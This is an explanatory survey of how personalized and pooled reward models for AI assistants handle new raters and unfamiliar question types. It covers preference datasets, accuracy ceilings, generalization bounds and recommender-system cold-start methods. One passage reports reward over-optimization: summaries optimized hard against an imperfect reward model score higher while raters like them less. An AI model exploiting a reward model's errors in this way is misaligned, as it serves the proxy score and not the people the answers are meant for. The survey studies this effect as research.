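# How Reward Models Handle New Raters and Unfamiliar Questions

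## Reward models, raters and the cold start problem

A reward model is a machine-learning model that gives a candidate answer to a question a single score, meant to predict how well people will like it. Companies that build AI assistants use these scores in training because people could not judge every answer an assistant writes. The reward model learns from many thousands of recorded choices, in each of which a person reads two answers to the same question and marks the better one. A rater is anyone whose choices train, adapt or test the model. Papers also call raters annotators, labelers or users.

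A reward model faces a cold start when it has little or no earlier data on the rater or the type of question it must predict for. The term comes from recommender systems, such as those that suggest films. *PersonalLLM* (Zollo, Siah and colleagues, 2024) applies it to language models, for both new people and new topics.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) set out the general scheme as a research program. A reward model learns the goal from a user's feedback, and reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, then finds behavior that scores well. They assumed that for many tasks a person can judge a result more easily than produce it. They also limited the problem to one system and one user, and did not address whose preferences should count. In practice, one person cannot supply enough choices for training, so developers collect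 choices from many raters and then offer the assistant to people outside that group.

### From choices to scores

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (2020) applied the procedure to a narrow task, summarizing Reddit posts. Hired raters compared pairs of summaries of the same post. The researchers took a language model that could already write summaries, added an output layer that produces a single number, and adjusted the model until it tended to give higher numbers to the summaries raters had picked.

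The link between two scores and a choice is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers, and the sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), turns any number z into a probability between 0 and 1. If answer A scores 2.0 and answer B scores 1.0, the difference is 1 and the formula gives A a 73% chance of being the rater's choice. A difference of 0 gives 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the probability, so a score is meaningful only relative to the scores of other answers to the same question.

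For each recorded choice, the training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the answer the rater picked. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the rater picked A and 1.31 if the rater picked B. The training algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers little by little to reduce the total loss over all recorded choices.

Suppose a hundred raters judge this pair and 73 pick A. The loss is lowest at a score difference of about 1. It would be lowest at the same place if all hundred had identical tastes and each picked A 73% of the time. A pooled reward model is trained on everyone's choices without regard to who made them, so it cannot distinguish raters who disagree with each other from raters who are each undecided. A personalized reward model uses the same formula but lets the score depend on the rater as well as the answer. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues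 (2025) point out in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* that this requires little extra data, just an anonymous rater ID attached to each choice.

Developers use the scores in two main ways. In reinforcement learning, the assistant writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Best-of-N sampling needs no further training. The assistant writes N answers, and the user gets the one with the highest score. In both cases, the reward model's mistakes matter more as optimization increases. When Stiennon and colleagues optimized summaries lightly against an early reward model, raters liked the results better. With more optimization the summaries got worse, and eventually the scores were negatively correlated with the raters' preferences. The researchers added a penalty for drifting far from the original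 model's writing, partly to keep the summaries similar to those the reward model had seen. Because optimization favors answers that the reward model scores too highly, an error about a new rater's taste can affect the answers that rater receives.

### New raters and new question types

Rater and question can each be familiar or new, which gives four situations.

| | Question type in the training data | Question type not in the training data |
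|---|---|---|
| **Rater in the training data** | Predict more choices by a known person on familiar ground. Only the particular question and answers are new. | Work out how a known person's tastes carry over to a kind of question that nobody judged in training. |
| **Rater not in the training data** | Find out which of the known patterns of taste fits this person. Other people's choices show how such questions divide opinion. | Do both at once, with no history for the person and no choices by anyone on questions of this type. |

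A topic can be new for one rater even though other raters have covered it thoroughly, as when a rater whose earlier choices all concern cooking asks about politics. The model can then draw on the other raters' choices, so this case is milder than a type of question that nobody has judged, where the model can only extrapolate.

Barreto and colleagues define intra-user generalization as predicting well for the raters in the training data, on questions and answers they have not judged. Inter-user generalization means predicting well for anyone in the rater population, the whole group from which the raters came, whether or not that person contributed data. They formalize each as an expected loss, the first over the training raters and the second over the entire population. Both losses are averaged over questions from the same distribution as the training data, so neither term covers the right-hand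 column of the table. A good inter-user result is therefore no evidence about unfamiliar types of question. That result also may not carry over to the assistant's eventual users if they are unlike the people hired to rate.

"Unseen user" is a slipperier phrase, because papers use it for people about whom the model has very different amounts of information.

- **No information.** Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, trained a personalized language model that stores a learned list of numbers for each known person. For an unknown person the model uses one generic list, trained to capture what the known people had in common. Every newcomer gets the same treatment.
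- **Only a profile.** The model has a person's age, gender and employment, say, or a self-description, and no choices at all. One of the comparison systems in *PRISM-X* worked from demographic facts alone, which the researchers wrote into the language model's instructions.
- **A few adaptation examples.** Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, define unseen users as people who were absent from training but supply a few choices at test time, to which the model can then fit itself.

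Most published accuracy figures for personalized reward models concern people who supply adaptation examples, and the number of examples varies widely. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) allows each unseen rater about four examples on one dataset, nine on another and fifty on a third. Accuracy measured after fifty examples per person gives little idea of how well the method would do on that person's first question.

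### The three main datasets

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English-speaking people, born in 75 countries, through a crowdwork platform in late 2023. Each person filled in a survey about themselves and how they wanted AI to behave, then held six conversations with language models: two on anything they liked, two on something that touched their values and two on something controversial where they live. They wrote each opening question themselves, received up to four answers from a pool of 21 models, and rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded each rating as a number from 1 to 100, which the raters didn't see. For any two answers to the same question, the higher-rated one can be treated as the person's choice.

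PRISM is the best of the three for testing whether a method works across many real and varied people, on subjects where they are likely to disagree. It also includes profiles, so one can test how much a profile helps. However, it has little data per person. Bose and colleagues kept the nearly 1,300 people with at least six conversations, set half of each person's data aside for testing, and had fewer than four examples per person left to learn from. With so little data, an accuracy figure for any single participant is close to meaningless, and only averages over hundreds of people are informative.

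Another limitation is that participants wrote their own questions, so two of them hardly ever judged the same pair of answers, and the data rarely show a disagreement directly. Kirk and colleagues note in *PRISM-X* that people's preferences are partly related to what they ask, so a model trained on pooled data can infer some of a person's preferences from the question alone. The sample also leans White, Western and educated, and the researchers told the models to keep answers to 50 words or fewer.

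By contrast, the Reddit dataset of Stiennon and colleagues, known as TL;DR (for "too long; didn't read"), has few raters but many choices from each. Once researchers drop everyone with fewer than fifty choices, forty raters remain. They average about 4,000 pairs each according to Bose and colleagues, or about 3,750 according to Cai and colleagues. That is enough to measure accuracy precisely for one rater and to track how it changes with more adaptation examples. But the usual split leaves only twenty unseen raters, all doing the same task.

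They are also an odd group for studying personal taste. The OpenAI researchers trained every rater to agree with the researchers' own judgments, showed raters where they had differed, and dismissed the weakest performers. This makes sense if the aim is one reliable standard of quality, but it removes much of the variation that a personalized reward model is supposed to capture. A small gain from personalization on TL;DR is therefore weak evidence that personalization has little to offer elsewhere.

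PersonalLLM uses simulated raters instead of human ones. Zollo and colleagues took 10,402 open-ended prompts, generated eight answers to each with leading language models of the time, and scored every answer with ten existing reward models. Each simulated rater is a set of ten weights, and the rater's score for an answer is the weighted sum of the ten reward models' scores. The researchers draw the weights at random, and one setting controls how much the raters differ, ranging from raters who each nearly copy a single reward model to raters who all use nearly the same blend.

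This makes it possible to create a thousand or ten thousand raters, have them all judge the same pairs, and vary how much they differ, which would be too expensive with people. Zollo and colleagues do not claim that the simulated raters accurately represent real individuals. They compared the simulated population with American opinion surveys, and its distribution of answers had a similarity score of 0.839 out of 1, higher than any of the language models in the earlier study from which they took the test. But this test compares populations, and a population can have the right mix of opinions even if no single member combines them as a person would. Barreto and colleagues add that each underlying reward model already averages over many people, so some individual differences have probably been lost.

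PersonalLLM's design also gives some methods an advantage. The reward models of Barreto, Bose, Cai and their colleagues all represent a person's preferences as a weighted sum of shared scores, and PersonalLLM builds its simulated raters the same way. High accuracy on PersonalLLM shows that a method can recover such weights from a few choices. Testing whether real people's preferences have that form requires real raters.

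### Pairwise accuracy and its ceiling

Researchers usually report pairwise accuracy, the share of answer pairs in which the model gives the higher score to the answer the rater preferred. Random guessing gets 50% on average. Cai and colleagues compute accuracy for each rater and then average over raters, so a rater with thousands of pairs counts as much as one with four. Pairwise accuracy doesn't measure how far apart the two scores are, so a pair scored 2.01 to 2.00 counts the same as one scored 5 to 0.

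The highest attainable accuracy is below 100% because raters do not always agree with themselves. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a small retest in which ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days, with their earlier choices hidden. Consistency was low on pairs where they had first called one answer only slightly better, and the researchers tested their models only on pairs where one answer was judged "much better". *PRISM-X*, for which 530 of the PRISM participants returned, allows a larger check within a single sitting. Participants both rated and ranked four models, and the top-rated model was also the top-ranked one 68.8% of the time. Kirk and colleagues report an average rank correlation of 0.57, which means that, ignoring ties, the ratings and rankings put a little under 80% of pairs in the same order. Participants were judging whole conversations,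 so this figure is only a rough guide to single answers.

The ceiling on a model's accuracy at predicting a rater's choices is higher than the rater's rate of self-agreement. Suppose a rater prefers A to B four times out of five. Two separate judgments by this rater will match 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), but a model that always predicts A will be right 80% of the time. No model can exceed this ceiling, however much data the rater supplies.

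Stiennon and colleagues found that different raters agreed 72% of the time in the TL;DR training data. Some of the remaining 28% comes from raters' inconsistency in their own judgments, which nobody can predict, and some comes from lasting differences in taste, which a personalized reward model could in principle learn. The 72% figure doesn't show how much each contributes, and the dataset is poorly suited to finding out because most pairs have a label from only one rater.

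Accuracy figures are therefore hard to compare across datasets. For unseen raters, the pooled reward model of Bose and colleagues reached 86.4% on the most diverse version of PersonalLLM, 61.0% on PRISM and 60.0% on TL;DR with 100 training pairs per seen rater. PersonalLLM's simulated raters are perfectly consistent, and its test pairs set each rater's favorite of eight answers against its least favorite, which makes the comparison very easy. Results vary even on the same dataset. Cai and colleagues trained a pooled model on TL;DR with the same number of pairs per rater and got 67.8%. The difference of nearly eight points is larger than any gain from personalization that either group reports on TL;DR.

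## One shared reward model facing new raters

A pooled reward model can make a prediction for a new rater immediately, but it predicts the average opinion of the people it learned from. Suppose a question has two answers, A and B, and let z be the probability that a given rater prefers A. z may be near 1 for some raters and near 0 for others. As Barreto and colleagues explain, the pooled model's target is E[z], the mean of z over the rater population, which doesn't capture how widely raters vary around that mean.

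They give the example of a subjective question on which 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% the other. A developer who cannot tell people apart can always give the more popular answer, which leaves 49% of people unhappy. Choosing at random in proportion to popularity is no better, since it leaves everybody unhappy about half the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 51% preference corresponds to a score difference of only 0.04, but best-of-N sampling picks the higher-scoring answer however small the difference is.

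Barreto and colleagues generalize the example as a guessing game. A player picks A or B, a random member of the population then states a preference, and the player wins if the two match. The best strategy is to pick the more popular answer every time, which wins with probability max(E[z], 1 − E[z]). Now let the player find out who the rater is before picking. The winning probability becomes E[max(z, 1 − z)], and

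E[max(z, 1 − z)] ≥ max(E[z], 1 − E[z])

The informed player can't do worse than the uninformed one, because they can still follow the majority. How much better they do depends on how preferences vary between raters. If the 51/49 split comes from people who are each completely certain, knowing the rater raises the winning rate from 51% to 100%. If every person chooses A with probability 0.51, knowing the rater doesn't help. In between, suppose half the people have z = 0.8 and half have z = 0.3. The average is 0.55, so the uninformed player wins 55% of the time and the informed player 75%. Knowing the rater helps only when raters fall on opposite sides of 50%, because if everyone leans the same way, even if some lean more strongly, the majority choice is already the best one for each of them.

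A small difference between two answers' scores may not be a reliable sign that a new rater could prefer the lower-scored one. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) compared the score differences that reward models assign to pairs on which annotators agreed and to pairs on which they split. The differences were similar, even for a model trained on every annotator's label. So although the training loss targets the average opinion, an actual model can strongly favor one answer when the people it learned from were divided.

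### The InstructGPT test

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) made an early measurement of how much accuracy a pooled reward model loses on new raters. Their paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions, using labels from about 40 contractors hired through Upwork and Scale AI. The researchers split the labelers into five groups, trained a reward model on four and tested it on the fifth, rotating until each group had been left out, with three random seeds. The reward models predicted the choices of labelers in the training groups 72.4% of the time (± 0.4) and those of the left-out labelers 69.6% of the time (± 0.9).

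Accuracy fell by 2.8 points, about an eighth of the models' advantage over the 50% that guessing achieves. Even the lower accuracy is not far from the 72.6% rate at which any two training labelers agreed.

But the left-out labelers came from the same hiring pool as the rest. All of them had passed a screening test for sensitivity to the preferences of different demographic groups and skill at spotting harmful output. They worked from the same detailed instructions and could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room. With five roughly equal groups, each model was trained on the preferences of about 32 labelers and tested on those of about eight others. The result is good evidence that the reward model had not memorized the quirks of particular contractors, but weak evidence that it could predict the preferences of people OpenAI would not have hired.

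OpenAI also recruited a second set of labelers who produced no training data. They came from the same vendors but skipped the screening test, and they preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's at about the same rate as the training labelers did. This tested the finished assistant, not the reward model. The training labelers also preferred the largest InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 85% of the time, and people with quite different tastes will notice a quality gap that wide. By one measure, the unscreened labelers were no more varied than the screened ones, since they agreed with each other more often, 77.3% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues called the experiment preliminary and asked for work on broader groups of users and on inputs where people disagree about the right behavior.

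### Learning the annotator instead of the task

Some of a model's accuracy on familiar people can come from recognizing them. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) looked for this effect in BERT, a small language model by later standards, using three datasets for training and testing language understanding. Unlike a reward model's raters, the annotators in these datasets wrote the test items themselves, and a few of them produced most of the material.

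Geva and colleagues first added an anonymous annotator ID to each item. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, accuracy rose from 52.2% to 56.4%. It rose by less than two points on the other two datasets, and the gain on one of those, CommonsenseQA, could be due to chance. They then removed the ID and tested whether the model could identify each item's author from the text alone. It did this well for the prolific writers of OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA.

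For the third experiment, they removed all items by five less prolific annotators from training and compared accuracy on those items with accuracy on a random sample of the same size. On OpenBookQA, accuracy on the removed annotators' items was 12 to 23 points lower in all five trials. On MNLI, a collection of about 400,000 sentence pairs by 380 people, it ranged from 4.6 points lower to 2.5 points higher.

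Geva and colleagues tested whether a new annotator's questions were simply harder. They took the most productive annotators one at a time, moved between 10% and 30% of that person's held-out items into the training set, and removed as many other items to keep its size constant. If the items were inherently hard, a little exposure should have made almost no difference. Accuracy rose by 10 to 20 points on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA and hardly moved on MNLI, so in the two smaller datasets the problem was that the model was unfamiliar with the writer.

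How far this carries over to reward models depends on what the rater contributes. A rater who only chooses between two machine-written answers adds no writing style to the data, which may be part of the reason OpenAI's loss was 2.8 points rather than 23. In PRISM, however, the questions give a pooled model clues about the rater. If researchers split such a dataset by choices, the same person appears in both the training and test sets, and the measured accuracy will overstate how well the model does on new raters. Geva and colleagues recommend splitting by person.

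### Few raters and many choices

Barreto and colleagues put a mathematical bound on how misleading a limited set of raters can be. Suppose m raters, picked at random from the population, each judge n pairs. L_S is a model's average loss on those choices, and L_D is its expected loss over the whole population. They cap the loss and rescale it to lie between 0 and 1. Their Proposition 1 is that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

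|L_D − L_S| ≤ (1/3m) · [ g + √( g² + 18·g·m·(W/n + B) ) ], where g = ln(2/δ)

- **g** is the price of confidence. Demanding 95% certainty means δ = 0.05 and g ≈ 3.69, and demanding more certainty raises g slowly.
- **W** is the within-rater variance, meaning how much the loss jumps around from one choice to the next for the same rater, averaged over raters. The formula divides it by n, so more choices per rater wear it down.
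- **B** is the between-rater variance, which measures how much the average loss differs from one rater to another. It is large when the model suits some people much better than others. Nothing divides it by n.
- **m**, the number of raters, appears inside the root and also in front of the bracket. As m grows, the whole bound shrinks towards zero at a rate of roughly 1/√m, whatever n is.

Asking the same raters more questions therefore removes only the first kind of variance, so some error remains no matter how many questions they answer.

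To show the sizes involved, this example assumes a budget of 10,000 choices, δ = 0.05, W = 0.05 and B = 0.01. The two variances are illustrative values, not measurements.

| Raters (m) | Choices per rater (n) | W/n + B | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 500 | 0.0101 | 0.148 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.0105 | 0.043 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.0150 | 0.012 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.0600 | 0.007 |

The guarantee is about twelve times tighter when the same number of choices comes from 1,000 people instead of 20. Even if the 20 raters answered unlimited questions, the bound would fall only from 0.1481 to 0.1479. TL;DR is near the top row of the table, and PRISM is much closer to the bottom.

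These figures are upper bounds on the error, not estimates. With 20 raters the bound would still be 0.123 if both variances were zero, because so small a sample limits the guarantee however alike the raters are. The actual gap may be far smaller, as the InstructGPT result suggests for a similar number of raters. The proposition also applies only to a model chosen before anyone looks at the data. Because training picks the model that fits the data best, Barreto and colleagues prove a second bound for that case, in which g also grows with the logarithm of the number of meaningfully different models that training could have picked. This makes the guarantee much looser for a large network, though W/n and B keep their separate roles.

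Under the formula, the best use of a fixed budget is to collect one choice from each of as many raters as possible, which suits a pooled model. A personalized model has to learn how raters differ, and a single choice from each person reveals little about that, so in practice a developer has to compromise between more raters and more choices from each. The second bound also implies that personalization is a bad idea when raters all share the same tastes. A personalized model can represent everything a pooled one can and more, but in that case the extra flexibility doesn't help, and the model may need more data to do equally well. When raters disagree, it can reach a lower loss than any pooled model, for the reason the guessing game illustrates.

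### When the new raters come from a different population

Proposition 1 assumes that the raters are a random draw from the people the model will serve. Barreto and colleagues note that this may not hold in practice. When it fails, hiring more raters of the same kind doesn't help. If 70% of a firm's contractors prefer answer A but only 40% of its customers do, a thousand more contractors will only make the estimate of 70% more precise.

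Different populations judge the same material differently, and the clearest measurements come from a related task, labeling hate speech. *Multi3Hate* (2024) reports that Chinese annotators labeled about 63% of the items as hate speech and American annotators 51%. Because any two groups of annotators will differ somewhat, *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (2023) compared agreement between countries with agreement between randomly formed groups. Closely related countries agreed well by that standard, but culturally distant ones agreed significantly less than the random groups did. Neither study involved a reward model or a choice between two helpful answers.

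A clean test of how a reward model handles new raters would train it on choices from one population and test it on choices from another, with the same questions and answers for both. It would then compare the result with that of a model trained on the same number of choices from the second population. There are few direct tests, and none of those below meets all these conditions.

**Countries.** The closest study is *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026). It starts with two general-purpose reward models, a small one from the OpenAssistant project and the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3, and tunes a copy of each on PRISM data from one country's participants at a time. It then tests each copy on participants from the same country who supplied no training data. The table gives pairwise accuracy in percent.

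| Country | OpenAssistant, general | OpenAssistant, tuned | Tülu 3, general | Tülu 3, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chile | 54.5 | 60.0 | 63.6 | 63.6 |
| South Africa | 64.1 | 61.8 | 63.4 | 61.5 |
| New Zealand | 56.6 | 62.6 | 61.6 | 65.7 |
| Australia | 59.6 | 59.9 | 66.2 | 65.0 |
| Mexico | 51.6 | 60.9 | 51.6 | 52.2 |
| Israel | 63.0 | 66.0 | 62.7 | 62.5 |
| Canada | 60.4 | 63.6 | 68.8 | 69.6 |
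| **Average** | **58.6** | **62.1** | **62.6** | **62.9** |

The weaker model gained 3.6 points on average from local data, and the stronger one gained 0.3. Most of the weaker model's gain may have had little to do with nationality. Tuning on PRISM also adapts a model to the dataset's 50-word answers and contentious subjects, and the stronger model may have needed less of that adaptation. A model tuned on an equal number of choices from another country's participants would test this explanation, but the main comparisons don't include one. The test groups are also tiny. Oh and colleagues accepted any country with more than 20 respondents and set aside 15% of them for testing, so a country with 40 participants would supply six, too few for differences of a few points between countries to mean much.

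Oh and colleagues also tried training only on the pairs where a country's raters contradicted the general model, on the theory that these pairs capture what is distinctive about the country. Average accuracy on the country's full test set fell to 46.9% with OpenAssistant and 39.1% with Tülu 3, both worse than guessing. The models had in effect learned to reverse the general model's judgment, which was right more often than not. Their proposed method keeps the contradicting pairs but gives less weight to those the general model opposes most strongly, partly because a rater's mistake, rather than a cultural difference, is a likely explanation for them. The best version for each model averaged 63.4% with OpenAssistant and 63.0% with Tülu 3.

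**Platforms.** *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) trained otherwise identical models on votes from three internet forums, using 800,000 pairs of answers from each and treating the answer with more net votes as the preferred one. It then tested how well the models predicted the choices of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two chatbots and vote for the better one. The model trained on Reddit was right 55.1% of the time, the one trained on Quora 60.2%, and the one trained on StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, 62.8%. The source of the votes clearly matters, but these results can't isolate the effect of the raters, because the questions and answers also differ between the forums and the Arena, where language models rather than people write the answers.

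A model trained only on StackExchange's mathematics board scored 62.9%, matching the model trained on the whole site and slightly beating an established open reward model, which scored 60.2%. Wang and colleagues conclude that general human preferences carry over between domains. People who vote on mathematics answers evidently share some preferences with Arena visitors, which counts against explaining the results simply by differences between rater populations.

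They then scaled up to 15 million StackExchange pairs and models of up to 72 billion parameters. Performance kept improving on tests with planted errors and, for the larger models, on questions with a correct answer. They found no such trend on subjective preferences. They attribute this to the larger models becoming more neutral about style, such as length, while the people or AI judges behind some of the subjective tests were not. This is roughly what one would expect if extra data from one population helps the model judge quality that everyone recognizes but does little to help it predict another population's taste.

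**Expertise.** There seems to be no comparable published test that trains a reward model on lay raters and tests it on specialists, or the reverse, while keeping the questions the same. The mathematics result comes closest, but it does not separate the effect of the voters' expertise from the effect of the subject.

Kirk and colleagues offer some indirect evidence from the finished assistants. Returning PRISM participants preferred a Llama model tuned on PRISM's pooled choices to the same model with only Meta's generic preference tuning, and a personalized version did only marginally better than the pooled one. Both tuned models had also become wordier and more flattering, which people in any population tend to reward, so these results don't establish that tuning to the right population matters more than tuning to the right individual.

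### Opposite tastes in different datasets

Developers often merge preference datasets from several sources to train one reward model. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) found that the preferences in some such datasets conflict with those in others. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks down a long list of numbers into a few active features, on the differences between the numerical representations of paired answers. A language model then described each feature in words, and a regression estimated how much the feature changes an answer's chance of being preferred when length is held constant.

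To compare datasets, Movva and colleagues had a language model check 10,000 random pairs from each for the same features. Flippant jokes make an answer more likely to win among Reddit voters and Arena visitors but less likely to win in HH-RLHF, which Anthropic collected from hired raters. Arena visitors like an informal tone, while PRISM participants dislike it more than any other feature in the comparison. The datasets differ most sharply on refusals. Refusing a request lowers an answer's win rate by 31 points in the Arena data, whereas going along with a violent or illegal request lowers it by 14 points in HH-RLHF.

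A reward model trained on one of these sources learns that source's preferences. Movva and colleagues trained one on Arena votes and tested it on the safety questions of RewardBench 2, where guessing scores 25%. The model scored 8.9%, so it was systematically ranking answers the benchmark counts as unsafe above safe ones. After they reversed the labels on the 1,000 training pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, the score rose to 46.2%, and the model did no worse on the rest of the benchmark. This is a transfer failure with a known cause, but it measures the gap between Arena visitors' preferences and a benchmark's safety standard, not the gap between two groups of raters.

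The questions and answers differ along with the raters, so the opposite tastes do not show that the raters are opposite kinds of people. In Community Alignment, a five-country dataset, Movva and colleagues found that answers emphasizing sustainability had a win rate 34 points lower than others. Yet 75% of the annotators placed themselves in the political center or on the left, so hostility to environmental concerns is an unlikely explanation. The answers had brought up sustainability where the question gave no reason to. A reward model could still learn to score mentions of sustainability lower in general, even for a new rater who has asked about it.

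Raters within one dataset also disagree about some features. In Community Alignment, they disagree most about whether an answer should use paragraphs or bulleted lists. Most annotators prefer lists, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% prefer paragraphs. A pooled model will serve that minority badly however much data it has.

### Differences that the training pairs never show

In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, which introduced Community Alignment, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) point to a cause of failure in the answers rather than the raters. They first surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 everyday prompts and picked a favorite from four answers to each. Two answers stood at opposite ends of a value dimension, such as traditional and religious versus secular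 and rational, or economic and physical security versus self-expression. The third was balanced, and the fourth was a language model's default.

People in all five countries varied widely on both of those dimensions, so a reward model that perfectly matched a country's average would still misjudge many of its citizens. When 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all of their answers were secular and self-expressive, a range that covers 41% of the human participants' scores. Sets of four answers sampled from one model in the usual way included a traditional answer only 15% of the time on average.

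If raters never see a religious answer next to a secular one, their choices can't show which they would prefer, and hiring a more diverse group of raters will not change that. Zhang and colleagues tested this on PRISM's prompts, using a judge model instead of people to pick the answer that better fitted a given value. When they used PRISM's original answers, standard training methods barely moved a language model towards the chosen value. They then had a single model write four answers at once, representing diverse values. After training on those, the fine-tuned models beat the original models in around 70% to 90% of comparisons. The choices were simulated, but a consistent judge is adequate for testing whether the pairs contained the information needed to learn a value.

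Zhang and colleagues used the same method to collect Community Alignment. It holds 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the five countries, two-thirds of them in languages other than English. The median annotator made 67 comparisons, versus 19 in PRISM, and at least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 prompts. That overlap lets researchers see real people disagree about the same answers, which PRISM rarely allows. The dataset is also well suited to training on one country and testing on another, although Zhang and colleagues' own experiments concern how to generate the answers.

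### Raters who share working conditions

Raters from the right population may still work under conditions that push their choices the same way. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that people who label under sustained strain, for instance after hours of reading about violence or self-harm, may come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and validation. Their paper presents a hypothesis and an audit plan but reports no measurements of preference raters.

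If strained raters make a fraction f of all choices, and strain shifts their probability of preferring the comforting answer by d, the pooled preference moves by f × d. With f at one fifth and d at 15 percentage points, a 50% preference becomes 53%, and the reward model's score difference moves from 0 to about 0.12. Hiring more raters under the same conditions does not remove this shift.

Shared conditions would also make raters less informative as a group. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use a standard correction from survey statistics, the Kish design effect, which is 1 + (k − 1)ρ for clusters of k people whose responses have correlation ρ. For 1,000 raters in teams of 200, with ρ = 0.1, it equals 20.9, so the raters provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. With the illustrative variances used above, replacing 1,000 raters with 48 raises Barreto and colleagues' bound from 0.012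 to between 0.07 and 0.08. This rough substitution shows how much the bound depends on raters being independent of each other.

All of these inputs are hypothetical. Other researchers and journalists have documented psychological strain among content moderators and people who label harmful material, and some of the vendors that supply these workers may also supply preference raters. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk state that nobody has directly measured the correlation among preference raters, and they do not claim direct evidence that strain has altered anyone's choices between answers. Their most direct prediction is that a rater's liking for unconditional validation rises with cumulative exposure to distressing content. Testing this would require records of who rated what and when, which only AI companies and their vendors hold.

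## How recommender systems handle new users and new items

Companies that recommend films, books and jobs faced the cold-start problem long before anyone trained a reward model on chatbot answers, and many methods for personalizing reward models borrow from their solutions. A film service has a table of ratings with a row for each user and a column for each film. Most cells are blank because each user has time to rate only a small share of the films, and the service wants to predict the missing ratings.

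### Matrix factorization

*Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems* (Koren, Bell and Volinsky, 2009) explains the method behind most of its authors' winning entries in the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings. Every film gets a vector, a list of numbers (perhaps 20 to 100 in a real system) measuring how much of various qualities it has. Every user gets a vector of the same length, measuring how much that person likes each quality. Training finds the numbers that best reproduce the known ratings, so nobody chooses the qualities in advance.

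In this invented example, two numbers are enough.

| | War epic | Courtroom drama | Superhero film | Romantic comedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ana** | 5 | 3 | ? | 1 |
| **Ben** | 3 | 5 | 1 | ? |
| **Chloe** | 4 | ? | 4 | 2 |
| **Dev (new)** | ? | ? | ? | ? |

Suppose training gives the war epic the vector (1, 1), the courtroom drama (1, −1), the superhero film (−1, 1) and the romantic comedy (−1, −1). The first number seems to measure seriousness and the second action. Ana gets (1, 1), Ben (1, −1) and Chloe (0, 1). The model predicts a rating by multiplying the matching numbers, adding the products, and adding a baseline of 3 stars. For Ana and the war epic this gives 3 + (1×1 + 1×1) = 5, which matches her actual rating, and the predictions for the other known ratings are also correct. Chloe's missing rating for the courtroom drama should be about 3 + (0×1 + 1×(−1)) = 2.

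Training starts from arbitrary numbers and goes through the known ratings one by one. For each, it computes the error e, the actual rating minus the predicted one, and adjusts the film's vector q and the user's vector p:

q ← q + γ(e·p − λq)

p ← p + γ(e·q − λp)

Here γ sets the size of each adjustment, and λ pulls the numbers towards zero so that the model doesn't overfit to a few ratings. Dev hasn't rated anything, so training never adjusts Dev's vector. The same is true of a film that came out this morning and has no ratings yet.

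One rating is not enough to determine Dev's tastes. If Dev gives the war epic 5 stars, Dev's two numbers should add up to about 2, but (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) all fit. Dev may love serious films, action films or both. With the film vectors held fixed and λ = 1, the best compromise is (0.67, 0.67). A rating for the courtroom drama would distinguish between these possibilities, but a rating for the romantic comedy would not, because that rating depends on the same sum.

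### What the averages can do

Real systems also include averages in the prediction:

predicted rating = μ + b_item + b_user + q·p

In an example from Koren and colleagues, the overall average rating μ is 3.7 stars, people rate *Titanic* 0.5 above average, and Joe, a critical user, rates films 0.3 below average. Joe's predicted rating for *Titanic* is therefore 3.9, before considering his particular tastes. For a new user, the rating offset b_user and the taste vector p are both zero, so the predicted rating for *Titanic* is 4.2, and the system recommends whatever is generally popular.

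New items are a harder problem than new users. A new user still gets a sensible generic list, but without b_item and q, the formula predicts that Joe will give every new film 3.4 stars, which provides no basis for recommending one over another.

### Vectors from profiles and content

Other information can stand in for the missing ratings. Koren and colleagues give each user attribute, such as an age group or a postcode, its own vector, and add up the vectors of a person's attributes. The system learns these vectors from existing users' ratings, so a new user who gives their attributes on a form has an initial vector before rating anything.

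But people with the same profile often like different things. *Diverse Preference Augmentation with Multiple Domains for Cold-start Recommendations* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes this as a limit of such methods. *MeLU* (Lee, Im and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of two unemployed men in their twenties, one of whom watches science fiction and the other horror.

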